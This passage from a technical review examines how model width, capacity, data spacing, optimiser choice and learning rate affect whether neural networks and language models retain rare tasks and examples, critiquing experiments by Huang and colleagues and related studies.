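when the angle is small. After a gap of $G$ common-task updates,

$$\frac{\theta_G}{\theta_0} \approx (1-2\eta)^G \approx e^{-2\eta G}$$

With $\eta = 0.001$ and $G = 1{,}280$, the exponent is −2.56 and about 8% of the angle is left. After a gap of 64 steps, 88% would be left.

The loss is even greater when measured by performance on the rare task. Improvement on that task is $\sin^2\theta$, which is close to $\theta^2$ for small angles, so the fraction of the improvement retained is roughly the square of the fraction of the angle retained. This is about 77% after 64 steps and 0.6% after 1,280.

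The same calculation works for wider encoders. If a rare example has turned the encoder away from a common feature of strength $\lambda$, training on common data multiplies the angle by $e^{-2\eta\lambda G}$, so the angle shrinks more slowly when the feature is weaker. The table applies this to the five-feature example, assuming the rare example turned the weakest direction and that all the data in the gap comes from the common task.

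| Width | Strength of weakest common feature held | Angle left after 1,280 steps | Retention on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 1/9 | 75% | 57% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 85% | 73% |
| 5 | 1/25 | 90% | 81% |
| 6 | none | 100% | 100% |

Even with high retention, the model learns a rare task only if the gains from rare examples exceed the losses. Over 1,280 steps with the rare task at 5%, the rare examples amount to 64 steps' worth of training and multiply the angle by about 1.14. At width four, the other 1,216 steps multiply it by 0.86, so the angle shrinks by about 2% overall. At width five, they multiply it by 0.91, so the angle grows by about 3%. A small difference in retention therefore determines whether the model ever learns the rare task.

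In the one-neuron model, forgetting is exponential, with a constant proportion of what remains lost at each step. The curves that Chang and colleagues measured in language models flatten out much more. The one-neuron model cannot produce a flatter curve, but a network with many features that fade at different rates could, because the slow-fading features would make up most of what remains later on.

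### Changing the gap without changing the frequency

Rare tasks normally have both low frequency and long gaps, so comparing them with common tasks cannot separate the effects of the two. Huang and colleagues therefore ran a matched-frequency injection experiment, which varied the gap but kept the total number of rare examples fixed. They withheld the rarest of the 32 tasks for $G$ steps, then put all the examples it would have contributed into a single batch. They tested gaps from 64 to 1,280 steps and model widths from 32 to 256. The task made up about 0.06% of the data, so each injection filled about 20 of the 512 places in a batch at the shortest gap and about 390 at the longest.

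They measured how much of the rare task's signal the encoder captured. Because the input has 1,024 dimensions, a random encoder of width 256 captures a quarter of the signal, so they rescaled the measure to put chance at zero and full capture at one. In narrow encoders, the signal rose at each injection and fell back almost to zero before the next. Wider encoders kept more of the signal and added to it at the next injection. Longer gaps between injections reduced the final rare-task signal at every width, but much more steeply in the narrow encoders. The signal for common tasks hardly changed. When they repeated the experiment with tasks of unequal complexity, an encoder of intermediate width learned the task with the lowest total utility only when the gaps were short.

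Huang and colleagues base the accumulation claim on the contrast between wide and narrow encoders. In a small model, updates for frequent tasks undo each gain before the next rare batch arrives, so learning becomes an "update-and-forget loop". In an appendix, they suggest that what a larger model retains begins as a partial memory of particular examples, which would make memorisation "a prerequisite to eventual generalization for rare tasks".

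The synthetic experiments show wider encoders building on earlier updates, but they do not show that those updates begin as memories of examples. Every batch contains freshly drawn inputs, and the equations average over all possible inputs, so even the first rare update in the theory points towards the general rule. The updates build up a direction shared by all examples of the task, and the theory never describes an encoder that answers the training examples correctly but fails on new ones. A linear model with unlimited fresh data cannot settle whether a network first stores individual examples and later extracts a rule from them.

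### Is the gap itself to blame?

The best encoder depends on each task's frequency, not on when its examples arrive. If a longer gap makes the final result worse at the same frequency, the cause must lie in the training process. Forgetting is the obvious candidate, but the equations above do not predict this effect.

In the one-neuron case, a common step multiplies a small angle by about $e^{-2\eta}$ and a rare step multiplies it by about $e^{2\eta}$, so the order of the steps does not affect the final angle. For example, 64 rare steps in a row followed by 1,216 common steps leave the same angle as one rare step after every 19 common ones. For larger angles, $\tan\theta$ is multiplied in the same way when the steps are small. Order also does not matter for the full encoder if the steps are small and the decoders are always optimal, because updates for orthogonal tasks commute. A longer gap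 between rare steps makes the trace swing more, but the trend across many cycles depends only on utility.

The effect of the gap in the experiment must therefore come from something missing from the equations. One candidate is the optimiser. Huang and colleagues used AdamW, which scales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients, and they capped the overall gradient size. With these settings, a batch with twenty times as many rare examples does not produce an update twenty times as large. Longer gaps also mean fewer injections, with about 1,560 in 100,000 steps at a gap of 64 but only 78 at a gap of 1,280. The decoders are another candidate, because they were trained along with the encoder in the experiment, and the rare task's decoder received useful training only at injections.

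Some of the harm from long gaps may therefore come from weaker learning at each injection. The measurements between injections show that narrow encoders do forget, and the theory explains why they forget faster than wide ones. To test how much this forgetting affects the final result, one could start from an encoder already trained on the common tasks and freeze it between injections. If long gaps still led to worse learning, forgetting could not be the reason.

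### Failure without long gaps

Narrow encoders also failed on rare tasks in experiments without long gaps between examples of the same task. In the runs that tested the ranking rule, examples arrived at random in batches of 1,024. A task that makes up 0.25% of the data appears in about 92% of such batches, so its average gap is barely more than one step. The narrow encoders still did not learn the low-utility tasks, as Theorem 3 predicts. Huang and colleagues extended these runs from 100,000 steps to a million for six widths between 8 and 256. By step 100,000, the encoders had learned the tasks that fitted within their width, and they retained them for the rest of the run. Their loss on the other tasks remained close to that of a model that always predicts the average.

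An encoder that forgot nothing between batches would have the same limit, since it would still have only $N$ places. The million-step runs therefore support the claim that width limits which tasks a model learns, but they provide little evidence that forgetting between exposures causes this limit.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, explain similar failures in language models without a forgetting step. They treat a well-trained model as the best possible learner with a limited amount of storage. Like someone packing a knapsack, such a learner uses each unit of storage where it reduces the loss most. A rare fact is worth storing only above a threshold frequency, which falls as the model grows:

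$$f_{\text{thres}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Here $M$ is the model's capacity, and $\alpha$ describes how quickly its loss on web text falls as capacity grows. In an experiment with 10,000 invented biographies that appeared at varying frequencies, the estimate of $\alpha + 1$ was 1.28 from the loss on web text and 1.15 from the measured thresholds.

They also trained a model with 70 million parameters on a mixture in which 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the text. After 512 billion tokens, the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times, or about once every 170 million tokens, but its accuracy was still close to zero. The shortest lifetime that Chang and colleagues estimated for exact sentences in their one-billion-parameter model with large batches was about 13 billion tokens. The smaller model may forget much faster, but it would have to forget about 75 times faster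 for the gap between repetitions alone to explain the failure, so competition for capacity is a simpler explanation.

A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing from 1.28 million biographies, but when Gu and colleagues discarded half of them and kept the total amount of biographical text the same, accuracy rose to 37%. This result fits both accounts, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often, which made it more valuable to store and also halved the average gap between its appearances. They found similar thresholds for calculating the slope of a line between two points, so the effect is not confined to isolated facts.

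### What changes when tasks overlap

The tasks in the theory of Huang and colleagues are orthogonal, and the interference between them comes entirely from the shared encoder being too narrow. Evidence for this comes from *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022), which studied a linear model with no narrow encoder and more parameters than it needs to fit each task. The model was trained to convergence on one task and then on another. It was certain to keep the first task perfectly, whatever the correct answers were, if and only if every angle between the tasks' input directions was 0 or 90 degrees. Orthogonal tasks meet this condition, so they don't interfere in a model without a narrow encoder.

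Evron and colleagues found that after one pass through two tasks, the model forgot most when the tasks partly overlapped, at an angle of 45 degrees. When training alternated between the tasks many times, forgetting was worst for nearly aligned tasks, but it still shrank towards zero. They assume that a single set of weights can solve all the tasks, so repeated training moves the model towards it. A narrow encoder has no such solution, so repetition can continue for a million steps without helping.

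Real tasks share some but not all features, which may make interference worse than the orthogonal theory predicts. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) reports more forgetting between tasks with shared but misaligned features than between tasks with separate features. *FOGO* (2026), which presents an optimiser designed to reduce forgetting, describes a similar conflict in an ordinary image classifier trained with only 10% of the usual data for five of its ten classes. The gradients for the rare and common classes pointed in partly opposite directions throughout training.

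Huang and colleagues also make the rare task easier by specifying which task each example belongs to. Each task has its own decoder, so common-task gradients can overwrite the encoder that the rare task relies on, but not its decoder. A language model has to infer the task from the text and uses the same output layer for every task, so more of what it has learned is exposed to interference.

The rule that width $N$ holds $N$ features also follows from linearity. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a small non-linear model to compress and reconstruct many features, each only occasionally active. When features overlapped very little, the model kept the most frequent ones and ignored the rest, much as in Theorem 3. In other runs it represented all of them in partly overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The number of strongly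 represented features then grew roughly as half the square of the width, so a width of 100 could hold about 5,000. The four families of language models they examined also showed strong superposition, although *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they measured only the final layer, which converts internal activations into token predictions.

With superposition, a rare feature doesn't need a dimension of its own, so there may be no sharp width at which it becomes learnable. The features it overlaps with can still interfere with it, but this interference weakens as width grows, so wider models should still generally forget less. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) found that overlap mattered less for forgetting when a feature was strongly represented. A rare feature is likely to be weakly represented after its first few exposures, so it would be most vulnerable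 to forgetting then.

### Expressive power and sample efficiency

Small models may also fail to learn things that large ones learn for two more familiar reasons. They may lack expressive power, meaning that no setting of their parameters would perform the task. Or they may be less sample-efficient, meaning that they need more data to learn the same thing and would eventually catch up. Huang and colleagues call these explanations complementary to their own.

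Huang and colleagues chose tasks that even the small models could learn individually, so no task was simply too hard for them. But a narrow encoder cannot represent the whole mixture, and task frequency determines which part it leaves out. Changing the data can therefore sometimes have the same effect as adding width, as when the rare task in the example rises from 5% to 6%. Huang and colleagues suggest that raising a task's frequency may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also links forgetting to a lack of spare capacity.

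To separate slow learning from a permanent limit, they start from a standard formula for the loss of a model with $N$ parameters trained on $D$ tokens:

$$L(N,D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

More data shrinks the last term, but a small model is left with $A/N^\alpha$ however long it trains. If a larger model gets below that level with a finite amount of data, the small one can never catch up, even with more data; otherwise, it is only slower. This argument assumes that the formula holds for unlimited data, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may be false. It also concerns only the average loss, so it cannot show which tasks account for the difference.

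Both effects occur in the worked example. With the rare task at 5% and a learning rate of 0.001, an encoder of width four never learns the rare feature. An encoder of width five does learn it, but the angle takes about 42,000 steps to grow by a factor of 2.7. At width six, where the rare feature has no competitor, the same growth takes 10,000 steps. Over 100,000 steps, the angle would grow about 11-fold at width five and 22,000-fold at width six, if it stayed small enough for the approximation to hold. If the angle started tiny, an observer could mistakenly conclude that width five was too narrow, when the encoder only needed longer training.

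The million-step runs give slow learners ten times as long, but tasks beyond the predicted limit still show no improvement. In language models, Huang and colleagues found that size mainly affected how fast models learned the more frequent tasks, while on rare tasks smaller models levelled off at a higher loss. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) describes a related interaction in simplified networks, in which greater width can speed up training enough to make up for the extra computation, but a narrow model may reach its capacity limit before the difference in speed matters.

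## Whether larger language models keep rare examples longer

The encoders in the synthetic experiments were linear and at most 256 units wide, and each example came with the name of its task. Huang and colleagues mixed their two artificial tasks, comparison and modular addition, into ordinary pretraining text to test whether language models behave the same way.

### The training runs

Five models were trained with OLMo's architecture and code on Dolma, an open text collection, for up to 210 billion tokens in about 50,000 batches of 1,024 sequences. Each instance of a task replaced the first few tokens of a sequence. In "address analyze pony", for example, the first two words are the symbols to compare and "pony" is the answer, meaning "true".

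The models differ mainly in width, although the smallest also has eight layers instead of sixteen. The last column of the table shows the full 210 billion tokens divided by the number of parameters.

| Model | Parameters | Width | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 64 | 30,000 |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 192 | 7,300 |
| 300M | 371 million | 1,024 | 570 |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 2,048 | 160 |
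| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4,096 | 45 |

Task frequency ranged from one instance every ten batches to about 1,000 per batch, or roughly one per sequence. Over 50,000 batches, a model trains on each of the 5,000 training pairs about 10,000 times at the highest frequency and about ten times at one instance per batch.

### Which models learned the tasks

Larger models learned the rarer tasks much better than smaller ones. They had a lower loss on the training pairs and answered more of the held-out pairs correctly, so they had done more than memorise extra training data. On modular addition, only the larger models trained at the higher frequencies showed grokking, a delayed jump from fitting the training examples to solving unseen ones.

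A model could get some held-out sums right by memorisation, so partial success on them is weaker evidence that it learned a rule. Addition gives the same answer in either order, so if the split was random, about half of the held-out pairs also appear in the training set with the numbers swapped. A model that stored the training pairs and ignored their order could answer those without being able to add.

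Huang and colleagues also tracked two skills that models learn from ordinary text: adding two numbers below 100, and completing the phrase "it has increased from [number] to" with a larger number. The models learned these skills and the injected comparison task in order of frequency, which suggests that the injected task is not a special case.

To test whether smaller models were only slower to learn or had a lasting limit, the researchers plotted each model's loss on the comparison task against its loss on ordinary text. At 10 to 100 instances per batch, all sizes followed roughly the same curve. A small model took longer to reach a given loss on ordinary text, but by then it had learned about as much of the task as a large model had at the same loss. At one instance per batch, the smaller models left the shared curve one by one and levelled off at different losses on the task. Larger models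 also did better at this frequency when all models used the same amount of computing.

This is good evidence that size affects which rare tasks a model learns, but weaker evidence about forgetting. The small models failed even with one instance of the task in every batch, which left no gap between exposures in which to forget it. The answer is one token among the 4.2 million in the batch, so its contribution to the update may have been too small for the task to win the competition for width that the utility theory describes.

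At this frequency, however, a particular pair returns only about every 5,000 steps, so the model has plenty of time to forget it. The accumulation claim holds only if this longer gap matters, at least at first, but the loss curves do not show whether the gap is what limits the small models.

### Features inside the models

Huang and colleagues studied a model that had learned the comparison task and found a single direction in its first-layer activations that encodes a symbol's place in the hidden order. When they replaced one symbol's value along this direction with another's, the model's answer changed to the correct one for the new symbol in 96% of cases. The model therefore uses the order to answer and does not just look up pairs.

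For modular addition, the researchers looked for Fourier modes, which are wave patterns that repeat as the numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Earlier research had found that small networks use these patterns to add. The researchers counted a mode as present in a layer if it explained more than twice the variance expected by chance, then summed the counts over all layers.

Models with more of these features were more accurate on held-out pairs, and larger models acquired the features faster. However, the test of model size used ten instances of the comparison task per batch, and at that frequency models of all sizes follow the same loss curve. The test therefore shows that larger models form the features sooner, but not that they form them in cases where smaller models never would. For modular addition, summing over layers also puts the 4M model at a disadvantage because it has half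 as many layers as the others.

### Gradients from ordinary text

Huang and colleagues tested interference more directly by comparing gradients. They injected 100 comparison instances every 100 batches into the 20M, 300M and 1B models. At each step they computed the gradient of the loss on all 10,000 instances, which gives the direction in which the task as a whole would move the parameters. They then measured the cosine similarity between this gradient and the current batch's gradient, using only the first-layer units that mattered most for the task. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

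In batches with injected task examples, the gradient's similarity to the task direction was 0.08 ± 0.02 in the 1B model and 0.04 ± 0.04 in the 300M model. In the 20M model, the similarity varied widely between batches, whether or not they contained the task. The gradient from the ordinary text alone had a similarity of 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20M model and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the 1B model. The researchers conclude that ordinary text interferes with the task in the small model but hardly at all in the large one.

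The numbers support a weaker conclusion. Gradients with positive similarity push the parameters in partly the same direction, so an update for ordinary text with a similarity of 0.10 should slightly improve performance on the task. Updates that undo learning would have negative similarity. The spread of 0.09 is better evidence for interference, because it means that ordinary text moves the small model along the task direction by very different amounts from batch to batch.

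Geometry explains part of the difference in spread. Random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions, and their typical similarity is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of dimensions. A first-layer unit has 192 incoming weights in the 20M model and 2,048 in the 1B model. If the researchers compared the same number of units in each, random gradients alone would make the spread about 3.3 times smaller in the larger model, and the measured ratio is about 4.5. Width may well protect rare tasks by adding dimensions, but that protection, unlike the kind proposed by the theory of shrinking common-task gradients, would not depend on the large model having already fitted the common data.

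The larger models also improved more on the comparison task over these runs. Huang and colleagues present this as better retention, but the larger models could also have improved more because they gained more at each injection. Dividing the gain that remains just before the next injection by the gain made at the last one would separate the two explanations.

### Longer gaps at the same frequency

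In the language-model version of the matched-frequency test, Huang and colleagues injected $N$ instances of the comparison task every $N$ batches, with $N$ set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100. They shortened the sequences to 512 tokens, which made each batch an eighth of its usual size. Short gaps gave almost the same task loss as one instance per batch, while longer gaps gave a higher loss. This shows that models learn less when the examples are bunched together. They don't report the losses by model size, so the test doesn't show whether larger models are less affected.

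Forgetting between injections would explain this result, but so might the bunching itself. A hundred instances in one batch produce a single update, with all their gradients computed from the same parameters. When the instances come one at a time, each gradient reflects what the model has learned from the previous ones.

The optimiser may also contribute, as in the synthetic version of the test. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) found that plain gradient descent learns infrequent words slowly, and that this is less of a problem with Adam. But Adam's rescaling can put bunched examples at a disadvantage.

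Huang and colleagues do not analyse this, but a rough calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose only the rare task moves a certain parameter, and each instance contributes a gradient $g$. With one instance per step, Adam moves the parameter by about the learning rate $\eta$ each time, or $N\eta$ over $N$ steps. With $N$ instances in one batch, the gradient is $Ng$ once and zero for the rest of the cycle. The average squared gradient is then $N^2g^2/N = Ng^2$, and the total movement over the cycle is

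$$\eta \, \frac{Ng}{\sqrt{N}\,g} = \sqrt{N}\,\eta$$

For $N = 100$, the parameter moves a tenth as far as it would if the instances were spread out. This assumes that the running averages cover many cycles. If the averages are shorter than the gap, the parameter moves even less.

The effect disappears for parameters that also receive large gradients from ordinary text, because ordinary text then determines the average squared gradient under either schedule. The symbols were random words from the vocabulary, many of which also occur in ordinary text, so the true effect probably lies between these extremes. The similar losses at short gaps are also evidence against a strong effect, since according to the calculation the movement would already be about two thirds smaller at a gap of ten.

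A cleaner test would put at most one instance in each batch. One run could include an instance in every second batch, while another could include one in every batch for 1,000 batches and then none for the next 1,000. Both runs would make the same number of task updates of the same size, so any difference between them would have to come from the timing.

### Retention of ordinary text

The idea that larger language models forget less predates these experiments. In *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022), Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it as the most likely continuation. On about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text, larger models needed fewer passes to memorise 90% of the training data, even with the same learning rate. Larger models also memorised more before their predictions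 on unseen text began to worsen.

To measure forgetting, Tirumala and colleagues took a partly trained model, trained it once on a held-out set of text and then resumed normal training. The share of held-out tokens that the model predicted correctly fell quickly, then levelled off. They call the lowest value the forgetting baseline. This baseline was higher in larger models, so they conclude that larger models forget less.

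A higher baseline alone does not show that larger models retain more, because they also predict text better when they have never trained on it. Suppose a small model predicts 35% of the tokens correctly before the exposure and a large one 45%. If both gain ten points and then lose them, the large model still has the higher baseline, although neither has retained anything. Accuracy also understates the decline, since in many of these experiments the model's loss on the held-out text kept rising after accuracy had levelled off.

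Tirumala and colleagues also varied how many times, and at what intervals, they trained the 125-million-parameter model on the held-out text. More repetitions raised the baseline by around one percentage point, but the spacing between them changed it by only about a tenth of a point. Huang and colleagues found a clearer effect of spacing, but in a task where the model had to learn a rule rather than a fixed set of texts.

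Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) used a much better control in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the final 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, a model with about one billion parameters, and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs. They compared this run with the developers' original, which used the same data in the same order without these documents. They also measured the other document in each pair, which neither run contained.

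One exposure to an arXiv paper raised its log probability by an average of 0.023 per token more than that of its held-out partner. Papers the model had never trained on still gained 0.042 per token, probably because so many of the inserted documents were arXiv papers. Without the held-out papers as a control, the effect of one exposure would have looked nearly three times as large.

For documents inserted once, 68% of the peak effect remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper bounds because the first measurement came on average about 500 steps after the model saw the document, when it had already lost part of the gain.

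The curve is close to the one that Chang and colleagues fitted to duplicated passages in a model about seven times as large. If that line is set to 100% at 500 steps, it falls to 72% at 1,500 steps, 41% at 5,000 and 15% at 14,000. The comparison shows no sign that the larger model kept its traces longer, but it is loose, because the learning rate in the newer run fell to zero, which slows forgetting, and Chang and colleagues inserted each passage ten times. Their own comparison of two model sizes gave mixed results. Banaei and colleagues tested only one model size, and repeating their design at several sizes would answer the question much more directly.

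### Forgetting one task while learning another

Studies of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier task while training on a later one, provide more comparisons between models of different sizes. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million pictures, then trained them to distinguish five kinds of object, such as cats and airplanes, and then five other kinds. While learning the second set, a model with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% in accuracy on the first, while one with 86.7 million lost less than 0.5%.

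Larger size reduced forgetting only in pretrained models. In one family of image networks trained from scratch, larger models forgot about as much as smaller ones. Pretrained networks also had less overlap between their representations of different classes, and this overlap shrank as the networks grew, while the family trained from scratch showed no clear trend. These results fit the idea that interference depends on how much a network's representations overlap, and they suggest that adding parameters does not by itself guarantee less overlap.

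These tests also measured retained accuracy on a task the models had learned recently. The models lost much more accuracy on the original 14 million pictures. After training on photographs of house numbers, the largest model of one type kept 63% of its original accuracy and the smallest kept 3%. Models of the other type lost nearly all of their original accuracy, whatever their size. Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion parameters, training them on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best combined performance on the two again improved with size.

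Other results on networks trained from scratch disagree. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) reports that wider networks forget less, and that the effect of width is surprisingly large. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), which studies models that control robots, also found that smaller models trained from scratch forget more, though it describes this investigation as initial.

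In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) attribute such disagreements to how much training changes a network's internal features. They trained image classifiers of different widths on a sequence of tasks. Under one standard way of setting the initial weights and learning rates, wider networks changed their features less and forgot less. Extra width did not reduce forgetting under another method, which keeps the amount of feature change constant. Longer training also changes features more, which may explain why the advantage of width disappeared in an earlier study.

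This kind of retention has limited value for a rare task that requires new features, such as learning the order of 100 symbols. A network that hardly changes will preserve what it already has but may never form the features the task needs. Graldi and colleagues found that networks performed best overall with an intermediate amount of feature change, and that this amount was the same across network widths.

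The clearest contrary evidence in language models comes from post-training, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models from several families and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting across most capabilities. Smaller models forgot more in a few areas, most clearly in how they handled citations. This result and that of Huang and colleagues can both be right, because post-training changes the kind of data a model receives, while Huang and colleagues kept the data mixture fixed.

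### Size or spare capacity

A larger model trained on the same data also has more unused capacity, and this may matter more than its size. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes an experiment in which English-language models of about six million parameters were then trained on Spanish. Models that had trained longer on English forgot more of it when learning Spanish. At 17,000 training tokens per parameter, a model of this size could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. At 20 tokens per parameter, it could learn Spanish without losing English if training also penalised changes to its earlier predictions.

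In a comparison of models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. Penalising changes in a model's predictions reduced forgetting much more than size did. Ordinary pretraining has no such penalty, though common material does keep recurring in it.

In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the larger models also had more spare capacity. The 4M model trained on about 30,000 tokens per parameter and the 4B model on about 45. The smallest model was therefore well past the point where the English-language model was nearly full, while the largest was still near the low end of the range. The results fit the claim that spare capacity helps with rare tasks, but they do not show that a large model would keep this advantage after much longer training.

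Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger language models or overtrained ones, which are trained on far more data than is efficient for their size. They chose task frequencies similar to those of skills that OLMo models learn from ordinary text, and note that model size may have different effects at more extreme frequencies. They also call for more tasks, since both of theirs are artificial and have a compact rule, unlike an isolated fact about a minor official.

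These experiments don't include a large model trained on many tokens per parameter, a case close to current practice. The seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model was trained on about 850 tokens per parameter, more than the 300M model in these experiments and about five times as many as the 1B model. Matching the 20M model's 7,300 tokens per parameter would require training the 1B model on about 9.3 trillion tokens, 44 times as many as in the longest of these runs.

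## How spacing, order and training settings change retention

Besides a model's size, developers choose how long to train it, in what order the data arrives and how large each update is. These choices can change how much of a rare text or skill the model retains, even with the same number of exposures. The experiments on these choices cover pretraining, fine-tuning and continued pretraining, which resumes a finished model's pretraining on newer documents. The last column of the table refers to exposures to the material whose retention the researchers measured.

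| Setting | Stage of training | Material tested | Same number of exposures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of other text around the copies | Pretraining | Exact texts, personal facts | Yes |
| Position of the copies in the run | Pretraining | Exact texts, personal facts | Yes |
| Learning rate | Fine-tuning | General skills, command of a language | Yes |
| Spare capacity | Fine-tuning | Command of a language, general text | No, fuller models had trained for longer |
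| Replay of old data | Fine-tuning | General skills, command of a language | No, replay adds exposures |
| Optimiser | Pretraining | General text, rare facts | Yes |
| Timing of reviews | Continued pretraining | Facts, code | Only the old data's share of each batch |
| Early exposure to later data | Pretraining, then two rounds of fine-tuning | Specialised text, instruction following | Yes, in one experiment |

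### The same copies in more text

*Hubble* describes language models with one or eight billion parameters, trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, the researchers trained a standard model and another whose data also included inserted texts, such as book passages and invented biographies. They chose at random how often each text would appear, from 0 to 256 times, so the frequent texts were not systematically easier to remember than the rare ones. They also deleted 7,540 ordinary documents that overlapped with the inserted texts.

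At the same number of copies, the larger model memorised less of nearly every kind of text after training on 500 billion tokens than after 100 billion, which the researchers call dilution. The shorter run had 48,000 steps and the longer one 238,500, so the copies of a text that appeared 16 times were on average 3,000 steps apart in the shorter run and about 14,900 apart in the longer one. According to the line that Chang and colleagues fitted to duplicated passages, a model retains 23% of a gain after 3,000 steps and 6% after 14,900.

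Factors other than longer gaps could also explain the difference. In the longer run, each text makes up a fifth as much of the data, so storing it is worth less when texts compete for capacity, and the model has five times as much other text to store. Dilution therefore shows that memorisation depends on more than the number of exposures, but not how much of the difference comes from forgetting between copies.

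The next table gives scores for a simple test on the two models trained on 500 billion tokens. Each score is the probability that a randomly chosen inserted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen text that the researchers left out, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
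| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The standard eight-billion-parameter model, which never trained on any of these texts, scored between 0.49 and 0.55 on the same comparisons, so a score of 0.54 after a single copy is no evidence of a lasting trace. The effect is clear in the larger model from 16 copies upwards, and biographies leave a stronger trace than book passages.

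These scores fit the claim that larger models need fewer exposures, but the role of width is less clear. The researchers also trained three models of different shapes, each with about 1.2 billion parameters. The narrow model with 32 layers memorised slightly more than the standard one with 16, and the wide model with 8 layers memorised less. Huang and colleagues mostly varied width together with total size, so their language model experiments could not separate the effects of width and size.

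Rewording the copies of a biography, instead of repeating it exactly, also seems to weaken the model's memory of the text and strengthen the link between the person and the fact. When trained on reworded copies, the eight-billion-parameter model picked out a missing detail from a nearly complete biography with 89% accuracy, compared with 100% when trained on identical copies. But when given only the person's name, it did better after training on the reworded copies.

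### Early or late in the run

To test the effect of order, the researchers trained six more models with one billion parameters. Each trained on 100 billion tokens with the usual number of copies of the texts, but all the copies fell within one half or one quarter of the run. The model given the copies in the first quarter did not have the texts memorised at the end of training. The model given them in the last quarter memorised more than a model given them throughout the run.

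Squeezing 256 copies of a text into the first quarter of the run, instead of spreading them over the whole run, cuts the average gap between copies from 188 steps to 47. But the first-quarter texts then never appeared in the remaining 36,000 steps, or about 75 billion tokens. Their loss fits the estimate by Chang and colleagues that in a model of this size the gain from duplicates vanishes after about 40 billion tokens. Some trace may have remained, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found that questions repeated 144 times still had a small effect after another 150 billion tokens.

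A text's position in the training order also determines the learning rate at which the model trains on it. In these runs the rate rose to 0.0004 over the first 5% of training and then fell along a curve to a tenth of that. The first quarter of training accounts for about 40% of the summed learning rate across all steps, and the last quarter for 7%. Texts in the last quarter were followed by fewer steps, and those steps were also much smaller. The smaller steps should have made these texts harder to learn, but 256 copies were evidently enough to compensate. An experiment with a constant learning rate would show how much of the later texts' advantage comes from recency alone.

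### Learning rate and the fragility of a finished model

A lower learning rate slows forgetting per step, but it also slows learning, so it is fairer to compare models once they have learned the new material equally well. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) made this comparison using four finished models of about one billion parameters, including one from *Hubble*. They fine-tuned each model at a range of learning rates on conversations with an assistant, then tested its general skills on six other tasks. Every model lost some of these skills. At the same loss on the conversations, models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lost more of them.

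Their explanation rests on how two quantities change with the size of a step. The first is the drop in loss on the new data. The second is the rotation of the model's internal activations away from those of the original model, which they measured as an average angle. Within a single step, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size $s$, while the loss fell by less and less for each further bit of movement. A simple version is

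$$\frac{\text{rotation}}{\text{drop in loss}} = \frac{cs}{as - bs^2} = \frac{c}{a - bs}$$

with positive constants $a$, $b$ and $c$. If $a = c = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, a step of size 1 rotates the activations by 2 units for each unit of improvement, and a step of size 0.2 by only 1.1. Large steps reach the same loss sooner but disturb more of the model along the way.

Smaller steps reduce forgetting only up to a point. *Forgetting in Language Models* fine-tuned English-language models on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Lower learning rates preserved more English at first, but below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without preserving any more. The formula has the same limit, because $bs$ becomes negligible when $s$ is small.

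In both studies, the learning rate used in pretraining also affected how much the model forgot later. The small English models forgot less if they were pretrained at a high rate. Rofin and colleagues attribute this to sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move from their current values. Moving them a distance $\delta$ in a direction with curvature $h$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}h\delta^2$, so for a given distance the increase is proportional to the curvature. Lowering the learning rate near the end of pretraining lets the model settle in a sharper region.

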